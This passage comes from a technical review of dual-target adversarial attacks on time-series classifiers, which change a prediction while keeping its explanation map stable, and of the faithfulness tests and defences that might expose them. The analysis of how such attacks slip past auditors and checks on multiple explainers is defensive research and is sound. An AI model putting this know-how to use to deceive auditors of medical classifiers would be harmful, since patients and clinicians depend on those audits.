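No other group appears to have repeated these experiments or published a reply. Wang and colleagues released their code, so at least the artificial tests should be easy to reproduce. They also took signals built to attack one classifier and explainer and tested them on a second pair. The attack still worked, but less well.

In the nearest follow-up, from August 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested how well the label-changing counterfactuals from their extension of TimeX++ withstand random noise. They added noise to randomly chosen time steps and checked whether the classifier still gave the intended label. With noise on half of the time steps, it did so more than 80 percent of the time on both the LowVar and FreqShape data sets. They attribute this robustness to the term that discourages changes outside the mask. An older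 method, CoMTE, was about as robust but altered much more of each signal.

This is encouraging for people who use counterfactuals in noisy conditions, but random noise is a much weaker test than TSEF. Noise doesn't push the classifier in any particular direction, and most of its effects cancel out, while an attacker picks the direction that does the most harm. Zheng and colleagues measured whether the label stayed the same, but not whether an attribution map did.

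## What the time series experiments leave unproved

Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can "decouple" a prediction from its explanation. This could mean only that the label changes while the attribution map stays the same, or, more strongly, that the map no longer reflects what the classifier used. The experiments support the weaker claim, most clearly on LowVar, an artificial dataset in which a short stretch of low variance determines the label. But Wang and colleagues also call the manipulated map a "fabricated" rationale, which is accurate only if the stronger claim is true, and none of their measurements test that claim.

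### A steady map can still be true

A map can have the same AUPRC whether or not it shows what changed the label, because AUPRC measures only how well the map matches a reference. Suppose a classifier labels a LowVar signal by the quiet stretch at steps 40 to 55 of the first trace. An attacker alters those steps, the classifier misreads their level, and the map highlights them. The label is wrong, but the map correctly shows where the error arose. Suppose instead that the attacker alters steps 150 to 160 of the second trace, and this alone changes the label. If the map still highlights steps 40 to 55 of the first trace, it is misleading, even though the label and the AUPRC can be the same as in the first case.

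Either could happen under TSEF, which alters only stretches that help with both of its aims. These may well include the stretch the classifier relies on. The paper does not report how much of the alteration falls inside the reference region. A simple check would be to restore the highlighted stretch to its original values and rerun the classifier. If the old label returned, the map would have highlighted at least part of the cause.

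The reference contains no information about the classifier. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that combine images and text, quotes Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the answer. Such an argument does not depend on how the model decides. The LowVar annotation is an argument of this kind, because it marks the stretch that defines the label and would be the same for a classifier that guessed at random.

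*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes language systems in which a separate generator learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. This trains the generator to produce plausible explanations, but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. An attack that steers an explanation map towards an expert's annotation also optimises plausibility.

Faithfulness would have been harder to measure than alignment because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted values and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Running one on the attacked signals would have given some evidence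 about whether the explanations were faithful, but not proof.

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on whether the explanations are faithful. They tested whether "stable, plausible explanations imply a stable, trustworthy decision", and found that this doesn't hold on LowVar. A perfectly faithful explanation would mislead an auditor just as much if they took its stability as a sign that the decision was sound.

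That reply is convincing for audits but less useful to an engineer who has to decide what to repair. If the map correctly identifies the stretch that caused the error, the fault is in the classifier, and a better explainer won't fix it.

### Different labels in the same place

When an attack on SeqComb changes the prediction from "both trends rise" to "both trends fall", a sound explainer should produce about the same map as before, since both labels depend on the same two stretches. The map shows an auditor which parts of the series the classifier relied on, but not whether it detected a rise or a fall there.

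This is common in the experiments. Wang and colleagues chose targets at random, so a signal that contains trends gets another label with trends about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise the target is "no trend", which has no location to mark.

Heartbeats raise the same problem, whether the prediction switches between the two kinds of bundle branch block or between either kind and normal. A cardiologist who calls a beat normal will also have checked that the QRS complex is narrow, so there is no strong reason to expect the map to change when the prediction switches among these labels.

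It is also unclear which classes the attack switched between. Wang and colleagues name three heartbeat labels when describing the data but list five classes when summarizing it, and their main example shows a switch from normal to abnormal. Zheng and colleagues list two classes for the same data set. If the classifier only separated normal beats from abnormal ones, the attack never changed a prediction from one kind of block to the other.

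LowVar provides a better test because two of the three possible targets place the quiet stretch on the other trace. With TimeX++ as the explainer, TSEF's average AUPRC was 0.845, or 0.155 below perfect. About 67 percent of the targets should have been on the other trace, and about 15 percent of all attacks failed. Even if every failed attack had a target on the other trace, about 51 percent of the signals must have received a label that places the quiet stretch there. If those signals accounted for the whole shortfall, they would average about 0.30 below perfect, which still leaves an AUPRC of about 0.70.

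In those cases the map stayed mostly on one trace while the new label referred to the other. This is the closest the study comes to strong decoupling, but it isn't conclusive. The attack may have disrupted the original quiet stretch enough that it no longer counted as evidence for the old label, in which case the map would mark part of the cause of the changed prediction. An auditor who knew the rule could also catch the mismatch between the map and the new label.

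### Random noise as a comparison

The case for worrying about TSEF rests partly on a contrast with PGD, which is supposed to scatter the explanation map and so reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the signals. This noise rarely produces the chosen label, so it gives some idea of how the map changes when no one is steering the prediction.

The table shows the AUPRC of TimeX++ maps against the annotated regions. The scores for unaltered signals come from Zheng and colleagues, who trained their own networks, so these scores are only a rough guide to what the attacked maps scored before the attack.

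| Data | Unaltered signals | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.258 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.847 | 0.471 | 0.465 |
| ECG | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.639 |

The contrast holds on LowVar, where PGD damages alignment far more than noise does. On SeqComb-UV, noise and PGD leave almost the same score. If the unaltered score is a fair guide, both do a lot of damage, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch PGD would also go off whenever a sensor was noisy. On heartbeats, neither seems to do much damage, and PGD produced the chosen label about 95 percent of the time while leaving the map about as well aligned with the QRS complex as noise did. TSEF raised the AUPRC to 0.713, but an attacker might not have needed that improvement.

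Wang and colleagues correctly point out that noise cannot replace an attack because it seldom produces the target label. But a monitoring system has to work on noisy recordings every day, and its false alarms matter as much as its misses. The heartbeat result also strengthens their general warning but weakens the case for their particular attack, because a wrong label can come with a well-aligned map even when the attacker has made no effort to preserve the map.

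These scores measure agreement with an annotation, which can stay the same while the map drifts. Suppose an annotation marks steps 4 and 5 of a ten-step signal. Before the attack, the map ranks steps 4, 8, 5 and 9 highest, in that order. Afterwards, it ranks 5, 1, 4 and 2 highest. The marked steps come first and third both times, so the AUPRC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.83$$

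before and after. Yet two of the four highlighted steps have changed, and software that compares the two maps could detect this. The reverse can also happen. A map that never highlighted the annotated steps may stay exactly as it was, with a low AUPRC and no drift at all.

Wang and colleagues used the unaltered map as the reference for LowVar, PAM and Epilepsy, and PGD clearly moved those maps, with AUPRCs of 0.25, 0.69 and 0.66 respectively. They didn't use that reference for heartbeats, so PGD may have moved the heartbeat maps in a way that the annotation doesn't register. They also didn't report the comparison with the unaltered map for noise, so nobody can tell from these results how often a detector that catches PGD would raise a false alarm.

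### How many signals met both aims

Wang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that meets both aims on the same signal, but they report the attack success rate and the average alignment separately. These two figures don't determine how often an attack met both aims at once.

Take 100 attacked signals. Suppose 60 receive the chosen label and 60 keep their explanation. If these are the same 60 signals, the joint success rate is 60 percent. If they overlap as little as possible, the 40 signals that lost their explanation all received the chosen label, which leaves 20 that did both. In general, with $p$ for the share that receive the label and $q$ for the share that keep the explanation,

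$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; \text{joint success rate} \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

The paper reports $p$ but not $q$, though an average AUPRC limits $q$ once an auditor picks a pass mark, just as the average overlaps did for ADV² on photographs. With a pass mark of 0.5, an average shortfall of 0.155 from the maximum of 1 means fewer than 31 percent of the maps can fail. The table applies this to TSEF with TimeX++, assuming both figures cover the same signals.

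| Data | Chosen label obtained | Average AUPRC | Lowest possible joint rate | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 85% | 0.845 | 54% | 85% |
| ECG | 95% | 0.713 | 38% | 95% |
| PAM | 61% | 0.876 | 37% | 61% |
| SeqComb-MV | 79% | 0.661 | 11% | 79% |
| Epilepsy | 20% | 0.912 | 2% | 20% |

The LowVar result still holds, because TSEF's lowest possible joint rate is slightly higher than PGD's highest. PGD's average AUPRC there was 0.258, so at most 52 percent of its maps can have reached 0.5. But on SeqComb-MV, the published averages are compatible with anything from rare to routine success.

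The pass mark of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a stricter one would give lower minimums. The minimums also assume that the map fails as often as possible on signals whose label the attack changes. That extreme is improbable, but some tendency towards it is likely, because a signal whose label does not change may also have a map that hardly changes. Such signals raise the average alignment without being successes.

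### Seizures that stayed seizures

That problem is most serious on the Epilepsy data, where Wang and colleagues tried to make the classifier miss seizures. With TimeX++, TSEF succeeded on 19.9 percent of the signals, PGD on 19.1 percent and ADV² on 19.0 percent. Because there are only two labels, the classifier still correctly output "seizure" in about four out of five cases.

TSEF's average AUPRC of 0.912 may mostly reflect those failed attacks. If every failed attack left a perfect map, the successful ones could have averaged as little as 0.56. PGD averaged only 0.658 with nearly the same success rate, so TSEF kept the maps more stable overall. The averages don't show whether it did so for the seizures that the classifier missed.

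TSEF's score also depended on its target. In the main test, the target was the top tenth of the unaltered map. When Wang and colleagues used the whole unaltered map instead, TSEF's AUPRC fell from 0.912 to 0.766, while PGD's stayed at 0.658. An auditor who compares complete maps may therefore have a better chance of noticing drift than the main test result suggests.

The evidence is better for TimeX. TSEF's average AUPRC was 0.981, so the maps of the missed seizures averaged at least 0.90. But PGD, which does not try to preserve the map, averaged 0.876. TimeX maps seem to change little on this data whatever the attacker does, so a stable map is equally weak evidence of a sound decision and of a skilful attack.

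A success rate of 20 percent could still be dangerous, because an attacker with full access can run the classifier and the explainer on each altered recording and discard the failures. The average success rate over a test set matters little to someone who needs one convincing recording, but it matters more to a hospital that wants to know how many of its recordings are vulnerable.

### Whether anyone would see the change

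Wang and colleagues set their 10 percent limit to keep the alteration hard to detect. If the signal fills a plot 10 centimetres high, the limit lets every point move by up to a centimetre. Standard ECG paper shows 1 millivolt as 10 millimetres, so the trace of a heartbeat with a range of 2 millivolts could move by 2 millimetres. This is about the height of many normal P waves, the small bumps before the spike.

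The limit can be even looser for signals with several channels, because the formula uses the highest and lowest values in the whole array. If one channel runs from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, the attacker may move every value by up to 1, which is a tenth of the first channel's range but all of the second's. Putting the channels on a common scale beforehand would reduce this problem.

*TSFool* illustrates that people notice changes much more easily in a plotted signal than in a photograph. A change of about 38 percent of the scale was hard to spot in one pixel of an ImageNet photograph, but the same relative change to one time step of a heartbeat produced an obvious spike. This is a single example with nearly four times the budget of the dual-target study, and an isolated spike is easier to see than a smooth change. TSEF alters connected stretches, so its changes may blend in better than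 a lone spike or the jitter that PGD can add across a whole recording.

The size of the change is only part of what a viewer notices. *TSFool* also asks whether the altered signal still resembles its original class. It divides the signal's distance from the average of that class by its distance from the average of the new one:

$$C = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $x^*$ is the altered signal, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the averages of the original and new classes, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the typical distances of each class's members from its average. A beat that lies 1.2 typical distances from the normal average and 2.0 from the abnormal one scores 0.6, so it still looks more like a normal beat. If the score is above 1, the altered beat looks more like the new class, so the new label is no longer surprising.

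In the dual-target study, the rule that generated the LowVar data shows that the new labels are wrong. For the real recordings of heartbeats and activities, Wang and colleagues assume that the original label is still correct after the alteration. That is reasonable for small changes, but they did not ask a cardiologist to relabel the altered beats.

*TSFool* reports two human studies that check whether its measure captures what people notice, but Wang and colleagues report no tests with people. Their results apply most directly to software that reads the label and the map without examining the signal. To find out whether the attack would fool cardiologists, researchers would have to show them the trace, the label and the map together, for altered and unaltered beats, and count how often they accepted each kind.

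## Tests of whether a time series explanation is faithful

Researchers test attribution maps in two main ways. They generate signals in which they know where the evidence lies and check whether the map marks it, or they alter the highlighted part of a signal and measure how the prediction changes. They designed these tests to compare explainers on ordinary signals, and even on those the results have been hard to interpret. Auditing for manipulated maps is a more demanding use of the tests.

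### Planted evidence

In the LowVar and SeqComb data sets, the pattern that determines the class is planted at known positions, and an explanation is scored by how well it identifies those positions, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This test assumes that an accurate classifier uses the whole pattern. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, because a network might use only the points where a signal changes.

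Suppose a signal has 150 time steps, of which 30 sit at a raised level, and the classifier looks only for the two jumps at the ends of that stretch. A perfectly faithful map marks two steps and gives every other step zero. The two marked steps bring recall to 2/30 at a precision of 1. The other 28 count as found only when the threshold drops to zero and the map highlights everything, at a precision of 30/150:

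$$\text{AUPRC} = \tfrac{2}{30}\times 1 + \tfrac{28}{30}\times 0.2 \approx 0.25$$

A map with equal scores everywhere would get 0.20, so the faithful map looks barely better than chance.

### Deleting the highlighted steps

A deletion test needs no annotation, so it also works on real recordings. It replaces the values of chosen time steps with values that should carry no information, such as zero, an average or random noise. If the map is faithful, replacing the steps it ranks highest should lower the probability of the predicted label faster than replacing other steps.

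Suppose a heartbeat has six time steps, and a classifier gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.20 when all six values are zero. Each step adds its own amount to that probability, and an explainer ranks the steps by importance.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the probability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rank in the map | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

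The amounts add up to 0.70, so the complete beat is "abnormal" with probability 0.90. The map's only mistake is ranking step 2 above step 5. We now set the steps to zero one at a time, in three different orders.

| Steps deleted | Most important first | Random order, on average | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
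| 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Deleting the three time steps ranked highest in the map lowers the probability by 0.60, but deleting three random steps lowers it by 0.35 on average. Only the difference of 0.25 is due to the map's ranking. Without the random control, an auditor could conclude that the map shows which steps the classifier relied on, when the classifier is just sensitive to any deletion.

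Many studies summarise such a test with the degradation score. It averages the gap between the two deliberate orders over $m$ deletions:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{least}}$ and $p_i^{\text{most}}$ are the probabilities after $i$ deletions in each order. The map scores (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.50)/3 = 0.45, and a perfect ranking would score 0.48. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the steps the map ranks lowest matter more than those it ranks highest.

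### Early benchmarks

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) combined the two tests. They generated 70 synthetic data sets with 50 time steps and 50 channels per signal, and planted the evidence by adding a constant to a block of values for one class and subtracting it for the other. They compared ten explainers and a random ranking on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers. To delete highlighted values, they replaced them with new draws from the process that had generated the background, so the altered signals still looked like background. Researchers can only do this when they know that process.

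The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer. Explainers often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps, including channels that contained no evidence. On an LSTM, a common recurrent network, deleting the values the explainers ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as deleting values at random.

The two tests also gave conflicting results. In most cases, the explainers whose highlighted values caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues concluded that a steep fall doesn't prove that a map is right. A map can also be right when accuracy doesn't fall, because the remaining values may be enough for the classifier to produce the same label.

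*XTSC-Bench* (2023) also compares explainers on stability. In one example relevant to audits, a perturbation-based explainer gives identical maps before and after a small change to the signal, while a gradient-based explainer gives cluttered maps that shift. *XTSC-Bench* still favors the gradient-based maps because they agree better with the planted evidence.

Researchers who work with real recordings have tried to make deletion less disruptive or less dependent on one arbitrary choice. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) review these efforts in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. Turbé and colleagues (2023) included altered signals in the classifier's training so that deletions would be more familiar to it. AMEE, a framework by Nguyen and colleagues (2024), recommends an explainer for a data set based on the aggregate loss of accuracy when the highlighted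 parts are changed, but this measure does not show which signals failed to respond. Another group compared 16 ways of replacing values and found that, on most data sets, none of them changed the label of more than 60 percent of the signals.

### Why the class matters

The six-step example shows how a whole class can fail to respond when steps are set to zero. If the same classifier is given a beat one seventh as tall, each step adds a seventh of its earlier amount, so the probability of "abnormal" is 0.30 and the classifier labels the beat "normal", with a probability of 0.70. Setting steps to zero flattens the beat further, which raises the probability of "normal" to as much as 0.80. The same ranking of steps then gets a degradation score of −0.06, and no ranking could score above 0.07, even though the classifier used the same steps with the same weights.

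Baer and colleagues found large differences of this kind on four standard data sets of real recordings. They tested two networks and five explainers, with up to 300 signals per class, and deleted up to half of each signal. To make the problem visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes it is half the gap between the class averages:

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\right|$$

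When both classes have the same number of signals, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On the FordA data set, one combination of network and explainer had an average score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001 when zeros replaced the deleted values. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had learned to associate certain values with certain classes, as with the flat beat, though the explainer may have worked less well for one class. Their results with other replacement values support this suspicion. On FordA and a similar data set, replacing values with 0.5 often gave better adjusted scores than replacing them with zero, even though the maps were the same.

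The choice of replacement value can even reverse the test's result. On Wafer, another of the four data sets, one explainer's maps scored 0.28 with zeros, which would suggest that they were informative, but −0.20 with random noise, which would suggest that they were worse than random.

### When the tests disagree

In their study of synthetic data, Baer and colleagues ran both tests on the same maps. They generated eight data sets in which both classes contain the same type of pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, but the pattern is twice as tall or twice as long in class 1. Each signal has 150 steps, and the position of the pattern varies. Two networks classified the signals, nearly always with more than 90 percent accuracy, and three explainers produced the maps.

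Maps for class 1 matched the planted evidence better than maps for class 0 in seven of the eight data sets, but maps for class 0 did better in the deletion test in six. Across individual signals, an explainer's score on one test barely predicted its score on the other, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the data set and class.

The tests measure different things, so some disagreement is legitimate. Planted evidence shows where the pattern is, while deletion shows which values the classifier reacts to. Deletion is in principle closer to measuring faithfulness, but a low deletion score doesn't show whether the map is bad, the replacement value was unlucky or deletion barely affects that class.

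The classifier's confidence also complicates these tests. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two networks to detect the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from images of single heartbeats. One was trained on plain traces and the other on traces with a colour fill that reflected the risk. In a deletion test, the colour network's maps looked far more faithful for seven of the eight explainers. Grad-CAM, the eighth, scored about zero on both networks.

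Most of that advantage came from the predictions. Within the colour network, the faithfulness score rose with the predicted probability of risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. This makes sense because a probability of 0.95 can fall much further than one of 0.05 when evidence is removed. When Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and for three explainers it reversed. An auditor who compares deletion scores before and after an attack would have the same problem whenever the attack changes the classifier's confidence.

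### Making deletions familiar to the classifier

ROAR, a method from image research, deals with strange signals by retraining the classifier on inputs that lack the parts an explainer highlighted. But the position of the gap can then reveal the label, just as a mask could in TimeX. The retrained classifier would keep its accuracy, which would make the deleted evidence seem unimportant.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by choosing the gaps at random. The method fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on signals with random values missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each signal. The test then deletes a random selection of the highlighted values, never exceeding that share. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a map highlights half of the 10,200 values in an activity recording, the test deletes at most 1,020 of the 5,100 highlighted values at a time, which keeps the number of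 missing values within the range used in fine-tuning.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made maps with a known order of quality by replacing growing shares of the scores in Integrated Gradients maps with noise, assuming that more noise makes a worse map. On PAM, the activity data set from the dual-target study, every method they compared recovered the right order overall. On Boiler, a data set for detecting mechanical faults, the methods differed when the test kept the highlighted values and deleted the rest. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.22 for plain deletion, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. A version with random gaps but no fine-tuning reached 0.53, so both the gaps and the fine-tuning contribute.

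Adding noise to an explanation map is a reasonable way to check whether a test can rank good explainers above bad ones. Noise affects highlighted and unhighlighted time steps alike, so the map gradually becomes a random ranking. An attacker can instead keep the map concentrated on the steps where an expert would look. F-Fidelity's success on noisy maps is therefore weak evidence about whether it would detect such an attack.

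### Scoring intervals instead of time steps

Cardiologists read a heartbeat by named intervals, such as the QRS complex, the PR interval before it and the ST segment after it, rather than one time step at a time. Two proposals from 2026 use these intervals, one to judge existing explainers and the other to build a new one.

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) turned diagnostic guidelines into reference regions for four heart conditions. They trained one classifier per condition, averaged the maps from each of 13 gradient-based explainers over many beats, and measured how much of the importance fell inside the reference region. The table gives this percentage for three of the explainers and for two comparisons that do not involve the classifier, one with random importance and one that uses the signal itself as the map, so that taller parts count as more important.

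| Map | AV block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| The signal itself | 12 | 35 | 61 | 47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28 | 29 | 96 | 81 |
| LRP | 50 | 5 | 97 | 94 |
| LRP with SIGN | 71 | 64 | 87 | 75 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP looked excellent on the two bundle branch blocks but fell below chance on ischaemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle. Nine of the 13 explainers fell below chance on at least one condition. These failures come from the explainers' formulas. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a flat stretch near a baseline of zero gets almost no importance, even if it strongly affects the classifier's output. SIGN, an adjustment from image research, replaces that distance with its sign, so a value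 of 0.01 counts as much as 1.

These results also weaken the case for using the QRS complex as a reference for heartbeat explanations, as Wang and colleagues did. When the raw signal itself is treated as the explanation, 61 percent of the importance for right bundle branch block falls in the QRS complex, nearly twice the random share, even though the signal contains no information about the classifier. An explainer that only follows the height of the trace can therefore look well aligned with the QRS complex before and after an attack.

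Gumpfer and colleagues say they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They do argue that a single classifier can't account for both 64 percent and 5 percent of the importance falling in the ST segment. But both figures could be correct by their methods' own definitions, since one method may describe how sensitive the classifier is to a value and another how much the value contributed. An auditor who saw only one figure could still draw the wrong conclusion.

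*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each interval a single score. The explainer removes an interval by replacing it with a realistic generated substitute, such as another plausible QRS complex, and measures the average effect on the prediction over many combinations of present and absent intervals. It can also score a patient's age and sex on the same scale. In a test involving an enlarged heart chamber, age ranked above every part of the signal for 62.5 percent of the patients, which a map over time steps could not have shown.

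Menadjiev and colleagues tested each explainer twice, once with realistic substitutes and once with a neutral filler. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between an interval's importance and the effect of removing it.

| Data | Explainer | Realistic substitute | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Synthetic | Integrated Gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 |
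| ECG | GRAIL | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| ECG | Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.43 |

On the synthetic data, each explainer beats the other when the test removes evidence in a way that suits how that explainer works. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and therefore report both columns. The ECG results are more reassuring because both explainers have positive scores in both columns, although Integrated Gradients and several other methods beat GRAIL with the neutral filler.

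Explanations that score whole intervals are easier to read, but they may also be easier to manipulate, because an attacker would have to hold only three or four interval scores steady instead of dozens of map entries. An interval score also can't show a change of shape within the interval, such as the one that separates left from right bundle branch block.

### Would the tests expose a manipulated map?

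A planted-evidence test would not expose a successful dual-target attack on LowVar. The attack steers the map towards the planted region, so the better the attack works, the better the map scores. TSEF's AUPRC of 0.845 on LowVar is itself the result of such a test. A guideline-based score would have the same weakness if the attacker used the guideline as a target. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that a fixed reference favours the same map for every model, even when models reach the same predictions in different ways.

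A deletion test has a better chance because it uses the classifier. Suppose an attacker changed a LowVar label by altering one trace, but the map still marks the quiet stretch on the other trace. Deleting that stretch removes evidence for the old label, so the probability of the new label should hold steady or rise, and the map would correctly get a low score. If the attacker altered the quiet stretch itself, deleting it would probably undo the change, and the map would correctly pass even though the label is wrong.

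Even in the first case, a low score doesn't prove manipulation. Ordinary signals from one of the FordA classes also score about zero, so an auditor would need to know the normal scores for signals with the same label and similar confidence. Attacked signals may also respond differently to deletion. If the new label depends on many small changes that work together, deleting steps anywhere could bring back the old label. The random control would then fall almost as fast as the test itself, leaving little difference for judging the map.

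F-Fidelity has a further problem because it runs the test on a fine-tuned copy of the classifier. An attack built for the original may not work on the copy, which could give the signal its old label before the test has deleted anything. The formula also counts how often the copy gives the correct label. For an attacked signal, an auditor would have to replace the correct label with the one the original classifier gave.

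The closest direct evidence comes from tabular data. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether their method, AXE, could detect the deception that Slack and colleagues had used against LIME and SHAP, in which a biased model behaves harmlessly on the artificial records those methods generate. AXE uses only real records. For each person, it finds the people who are most similar on the features that the explanation ranks highest, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. If a lender decides only by gender, an explanation that names gender scores close to 1 because people of the same gender all get the same decision, while one that names income scores lower because people with similar incomes get different decisions.

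Rawal and colleagues built ten deceptive models on the same three data sets as Slack and colleagues. For each model, they checked whether a method scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than explanations that named a decoy. AXE ranked them correctly for all ten models. They also tested two methods that work like deletion tests. One measures how far the output moves when the important features change, and it ranked the explanations correctly for seven models. The other changes the unimportant features instead, and it was correct for three. On one model of German loans, changing the decoy moved the output by 0.148 and changing gender moved it by 0.032, because the model had detected the artificial records and switched to its harmless rule. AXE's scores for that model were 1.00 for gender and 0.68 for the decoy.

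This case favoured AXE because a single feature determined the predictions and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with one important feature. It also involved a manipulated model, whereas a dual-target attack leaves the model unchanged and alters the signal. A deletion test on such a signal would at least not involve a classifier trained to recognise artificial inputs.

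AXE might still flag an attacked heartbeat, though for a different reason. The attack changes each value only slightly, so the recordings most similar to the altered beat within the highlighted stretch would probably still be normal ones. A prediction based on them would be "normal" while the classifier outputs "abnormal", so the explanation would fail the test. But the explanation could fail even if the map marked exactly the values that changed the label, so AXE would be detecting an odd prediction rather than an unfaithful map. AXE would also need signals that line up in time, which is plausible for beats centred on their spikes but not for LowVar, where the quiet stretch can be anywhere.

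The studies discussed here do not yet provide experimental support for any of these possibilities. Wang and colleagues measured alignment on their attacked signals, and all the time series benchmarks above used unattacked signals. The singing-detection experiment by Praher and colleagues comes closest, because it tested LIME's faithfulness on tampered recordings. LIME often failed, although nobody had tried to steer its explanations.

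## Audits and defences against manipulated explanations

A dual-target attack must change the label while preserving the attribution map, so a defence can either protect the label or stop the attacker from controlling the map. Protecting the label defeats the attack regardless of the map. Stopping the attacker from controlling the map helps only if someone notices that the map has changed. Many published defences do neither and instead make the map harder to change. This suits an auditor who fears misleading explanations for a correct label, but in the heartbeat case the attacker wants the map to stay the same, so a more stable map can help them.

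### Comparing several explainers

Zhang and colleagues suggest running several explainers on the same input, an idea that comes from their transfer test. The table gives the full results of that test on ResNet, as average distances between the maps before and after an attack. Each row is a set of altered images, and each column is the explainer applied to them.

| Images built to preserve | Gradient map | CAM map | MASK map | RTS map |
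|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| CAM map | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MASK map | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| RTS map | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No map (PGD) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack on one explainer disturbs another about as much as PGD does. This is fair on average, but the results differ a lot between pairs of explainers. Images built against CAM disturbed all three other explainers less than PGD did. An auditor using RTS as a second explainer would see an average change of 0.13 if the first were CAM, but 0.74 if it were MASK.

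Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between systems on LowVar, the artificial time series data set with a quiet stretch. They trained two systems, each with its own transformer classifier, one explained by TimeX and the other by TimeX++. They then ran signals built against one system through the other. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the AUPRC.

| System under test | TSEF built for it | TSEF built for the other | PGD built for the other | Random noise |
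|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.848, 0.845 | 0.677, 0.422 | 0.673, 0.256 | 0.014, 0.786 |
| TimeX | 0.835, 0.751 | 0.669, 0.361 | 0.655, 0.218 | 0.011, 0.632 |

Two thirds of the signals received the attacker's label on a system that the attacker had never seen, but their maps matched the quiet stretch much less well than the maps of merely noisy signals did. An alarm loose enough to tolerate noise would have a good chance of catching them. This is encouraging for a hospital that keeps its system secret. It is weaker evidence for adding a second explainer to an existing system, because the classifier changed along with the explainer. With one classifier and two explainers, the attack would change the label as often as a direct attack does, and only the second map would offer any warning. TimeX and TimeX++ are also closely related, so a less similar explainer might give a clearer warning.

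An attacker who knows about the second explainer can target both maps at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work. By the counting argument for small changes, an auditor who checks 36 entries of a heartbeat map under each of three explainers imposes 108 conditions, which leaves the attacker at least 252 independent directions in a signal of 360 values. Checking whole maps would impose far more conditions, but explainers often disagree about unaltered signals, so an alarm based on their disagreement would need a wide tolerance.

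The extra explainer could be one without a usable gradient. TSEF needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer, and Wang and colleagues note that explainers based on sampling or on covering parts of the signal would require a different kind of attack. Using such an explainer would make an attack harder but would not rule it out. MASK, for example, finds each map by running its own search, which ordinary gradient steps cannot handle, but Zhang and colleagues got around this by alternately updating the image and the map.

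### Training the explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues' second proposal, adversarial interpretation distillation, is for explainers that are themselves trained networks. During training, ADV² attacks each image $x$ to produce an altered version $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and the explainer $g$ receives an extra loss term:

$$\ell_{aid}(x) = -\,\|g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x))\|_1$$

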